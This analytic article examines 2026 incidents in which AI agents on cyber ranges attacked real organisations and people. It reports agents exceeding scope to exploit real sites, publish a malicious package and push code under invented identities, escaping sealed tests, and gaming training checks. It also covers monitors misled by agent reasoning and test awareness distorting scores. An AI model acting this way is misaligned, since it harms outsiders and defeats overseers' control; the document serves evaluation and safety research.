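| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company shared its name with a real one | The company was real but part of the exercise | It took user data, and no run stopped because the target was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the scenario named a software package that didn't exist, so it published a malicious one under that name | The internet was simulated | 15 outside systems installed the package, and it used one firm's leaked credentials |
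| Internal research model | Its target shut down, so it searched nearby addresses | The internet was a replica, until it recognised a real company | It broke into one company's systems, then stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Its target became unreachable, so it searched elsewhere | The machines belonged to the exercise | It gained administrative access and read personal information |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains the name collision. The company normally checks that an invented name is not already in use, but this time it missed a little-known domain. The prompt gave the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs the agents kept to them. In the few runs where agents strayed, they usually did so late, often after hundreds of turns.

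OpenAI disclosed a similar collision in August. One of its models, also in Irregular's environment and told that it had no internet access, exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation, but gives no analysis of the model's reasoning. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that upper limit, a company that ran 5,000 simulations before a release would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one incident.

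In AISI's July incident, by contrast, the institute had opened internet access on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44.

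In some runs, the prompt misstated which systems were in scope. A configuration error marked the intended entry point as out of scope, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which retells UK AISI's technical report. An agent that believed the prompt would have seen no permitted way to finish. The error explains only part of the behaviour, because AISI found that agents also strayed in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

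In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched a public code-sharing site for words from the scenario and found an unrelated project whose name happened to contain one of them. Activity there led it to a second developer, whose email address shared a term with the range's records. It concluded that both developers were part of the exercise and spent hours trying to get malicious code into the project, using invented identities to vouch for the code. A human maintainer refused it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

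Outside experts disagree about what the incidents have in common. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes them largely to people telling capable agents to hack and giving them the means to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers chose unauthorised routes whenever these looked useful. Both explanations fit the AISI runs, in which open access made the attacks possible for all seven models but only two carried them out.

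### What the agents believed

In July, Anthropic said its agents had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. But it conceded that a human participant who had to go to as much trouble as Mythos 5 did to publish its package would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise.

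Anthropic withdrew the claim about belief in September because it had relied on what the models said they believed. By then, its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of commands from the original run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified real-world evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions, attributed the results to a simulation in 72 per cent, and did not address whether the system was real in the rest.

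The researchers also replayed parts of the runs, adding signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it said the internet was real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the added signs. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, although in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

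Permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour more than realism did, as the model had already identified the company as real. The table shows the share of replays in which the model acted against the company's site.

| Added to the transcript | Acted against the site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
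| A note from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% |

These replays began partway through runs that had already gone wrong, another Claude model simulated the responses to further commands, and language models graded most of the results. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, although the September findings were less favourable to it than the July ones. It has engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate separately.

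AISI was more cautious from the start. Its August report described the evidence about the agents' beliefs as mixed, and its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI's researchers then rebuilt the test as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its victims were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less marked results in models from other developers.

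A false belief about the setting therefore explains only part of Mythos 5's behavior. Both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 responded far more to plain statements than to clues, which is the more useful finding for scenario design. Relying on an agent to notice that a website looks too real to be part of a range has failed repeatedly.

### A dilemma for range builders

The incidents seem to leave builders with a choice between a safe range and an informative one:

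1. A test of what an agent could do to a real company needs a range that resembles one, with ordinary-looking names and the internet access that attackers have.
2. Ordinary-looking names can match real ones, and open access puts the real ones within reach.
3. An agent under instructions to attack may treat anything it can reach as part of the exercise.
4. Names that nobody can own, together with a sealed network, prevent this but reveal that the setting is a test.
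5. An agent that knows it is in a test may behave differently, so its score no longer describes what it would do elsewhere.

The incidents support the second and third premises, but the first is weaker. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers rely on the internet, and that threat scenarios are less realistic without it. This is true of tools and documentation. But attackers also use the internet to learn about their victim. They can often find a real company's staff or code this way, while a search for a fictional company finds either nothing or a coincidental match. Such matches led Mythos 5 to pursue two strangers. For this part of an intrusion, a small imitation internet with pages about the fictional company is more realistic than open access.

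Open internet access also undermines comparisons between runs, because evaluators can reset the machines on a range but not the internet. In AISI's tests, one agent left an access token in public, and agents in other runs found it, took over the same account and left each other messages there. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the agents that used the token. Opus 4.7 found accounts on the real company's site that earlier agents had probably created. Runs that share accounts and messages aren't independent, so the usual formula for a confidence interval around a success rate no longer applies.

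As for the fourth premise, a sealed network doesn't have to reveal a test, as long as the scenario gives a reason for the isolation. Many industrial and military networks have no internet connection, and an intruder inside one wouldn't expect to find any.

Perfect realism does not guarantee belief either. Mythos 5 was on the real internet and still called it a simulation. It took the correct date, in 2026, as proof that the setting was staged. The internal research model, also on the real internet, ran a long series of checks and concluded that it was in a sealed replica, and it did so again in 75 per cent of replays. Both models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, which made a replica more plausible. Even so, no builder can make a range more convincing than the real internet, so the realism lost by sealing a range may reduce belief less than the dilemma assumes.

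### Names, imitation services and restricted access

Irregular now intends to recheck names before each run, because people register new domains all the time. This would catch a company that had appeared since the range was built, but not the problem with the software package. That attack worked because nobody owned the package's name and Mythos 5 could claim it, so evaluators need names that no one else can claim.

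Internet standards reserve some domain endings, such as ".example" and ".invalid", that no real site can use, but an agent will probably recognise them as fictional. Evaluators can instead register ordinary-looking domains and package names themselves, so that the names lead nowhere harmful.

Owning the main names doesn't prevent every coincidence, because a large range also contains invented staff, projects, servers and products, any of which may match something real. If a range has 200 such names and each has a 1 per cent chance of an unnoticed match, the chance of at least one is 87 per cent. Single words misled AISI's agent, and one model in Irregular's tests moved on to a site whose name was only similar. Careful naming makes accidents rarer, but only a network barrier can stop an agent that goes looking outside the range.

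Imitation services can supply much of what agents use the internet for. A range can have its own package registry, email provider and code-sharing site, much as ranges for people have long had an imitation internet. Such services would also have made Mythos 5's run more informative. Publishing the package may well have been a valid solution, though Anthropic is unsure whether the designers intended it. With a registry inside the range, the agent could have completed the attack harmlessly and received credit.

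Imitations are never complete, and agents look for the gaps. The internal research model took a missing public file store and a suspiciously quick reply as evidence that it was in a replica. It was on the real internet at the time, so these signs were misleading, but an imitation would have many genuine ones.

The remaining option is to let agents reach a few real services and block everything else. UK AISI is building such controls into its ranges and now requires staff to justify internet access in each case. An agent could still escape through any permitted service. In July, OpenAI models escaped a sealed test through the system that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When evaluators know which tools an agent will need, installing them beforehand is safer.

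Restricted access also needs monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's NCSC, told Scientific American that the common failure in the year's incidents was that nobody was watching. But a monitor can make the same mistake as the agent. When Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of its monitoring systems, the system flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

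Better prompts take little effort and help somewhat. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope into the Mythos 5 run, near points where the agent had done harm. The agent stopped 90 per cent of the time right after reading the reminder, but only 40 per cent of the time once it had taken three more turns. An instruction at the start of a 30-hour run probably has even less influence. Trainees have less of this problem, because the room and the people in it remind them of the exercise all day.

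Giving an agent a working way to stop also helps. When researchers told the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target. But an agent with this option may also give up on a task that is merely hard, so evaluators should check its reason before they record a failure.

### How awareness of a test changes a score

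Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It can raise or lower a capability score.

The dilemma's last premise can fail because an agent that mistakes a range for a real company may refuse to attack it, and the evaluators will then underestimate its ability. Opus 4.7 did far less against the real company once a notice said that access was not permitted, although its skill had not changed. An agent that knows it is in an authorised test has less reason to hold back. Telling the agent the truth about the setting can therefore make a capability test both safer and more accurate.

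An agent that believes it is being tested may also make less effort. It may decide that a shortcut is good enough because only the grader will see the result, or hide an ability that it expects to alarm its developers. Anthropic's search of its training records offers some evidence of shortcuts, but not of hidden abilities. Its classifier flagged between 1.7 and 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, depending on the stage, because the model had argued its way around a constraint. In 42 per cent of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check. In another 19 per cent, it invented an excuse to give up. Most of these tasks had nothing to do with intrusion, so the figures show that the habit exists but not how much it lowers scores on a range.

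A third possibility is that the agent guesses that somebody planted a solution. Opus 4.7 reasoned that the organisers had added one user to the database as the answer. Mythos 5 took several public services as a strong hint about the intended route. Both were wrong about the real internet, but on most ranges such guesses are right and save a lot of searching. They also give an agent a reason to persist where a real intruder might move on to an easier victim. Such guesses are much less useful on a range with no planted route, such as AISI's Zero Energy.

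Evaluators could measure the combined effect by running the agent on a sealed network and telling it in only half the runs that it is in a test. If the scores are similar, awareness of the test probably matters little for that agent and range. If they differ, the higher score is the better guide to what the agent can do.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

In a capability test, a legitimate success counts regardless of what the agent believed about the setting, so evaluators need to consider the agent's beliefs mainly when it fails.

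Tests of an agent's tendencies, often called propensity tests, ask what it would choose to do unprompted, such as whether it would attack an outsider to finish a task. Here the agent's belief affects the very thing that evaluators want to measure. If an agent thinks the setting is fake in a share *a* of runs, the observed rate of harmful behaviour is:

observed rate = a × (rate when it thinks the setting is fake) + (1 − a) × (rate when it thinks the setting is real)

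Two hypothetical agents both think the setting is fake in 90 per cent of tests but only 10 per cent of real tasks. The first is reckless when it thinks nothing is real, and the second behaves well when it thinks somebody is testing it.

| | Harmful when it thinks the setting is fake | Harmful when it thinks the setting is real | Rate in tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless in simulations | 30% | 2% | 27% | 5% |
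| Well behaved in tests | 2% | 30% | 5% | 27% |

The first agent looks five times as dangerous as the second in the test, but the second is more dangerous in real use. A more convincing setting would reveal this, but more runs in the same setting wouldn't.

Anthropic met this difficulty when it rebuilt its incidents as simulations. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that something about the setting was fake. Anthropic also warns that the program running the simulation made the models more likely to misbehave, so the rates are probably too high.

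The improvement in the newer models is hard to interpret for the same reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. Some direct evidence supports training. Anthropic further trained an unfinished version of Mythos 5 on a wider set of tasks that reward staying within limits. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the retrained model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But those scores also come from simulations, so they can't rule out that the retrained model had only become better at behaving well in tests. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still records biased reasoning in the newer models, though at a significantly lower rate.

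AISI tested whether models would continue an act of sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 never. AISI similarly cautions against reading too much into these figures, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. The zero for Opus 4.7 could mean that the model is safer or that it recognised the test.

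Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July incidents showed that some models can't reliably tell a simulation from a real setting, or don't act on the difference when they can, so an agent that is reckless whenever it thinks a setting is fake will sometimes be reckless with real people. If models could reliably tell the difference, it would be persuasive to object that attacking an imaginary person harms nobody and that a model which correctly recognises a simulation has made no mistake.

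Evaluators can also try to make the test harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test runs that none of the models tested could reliably tell apart from records of real use. That is a demanding standard, although a model that can't tell the two apart may still suspect that both are tests. The standard would be harder to meet on a cyber range. Developers have plenty of records of AI agents doing ordinary work, but presumably very few of agents carrying out authorised attacks on real companies, so range builders have little real use to imitate.
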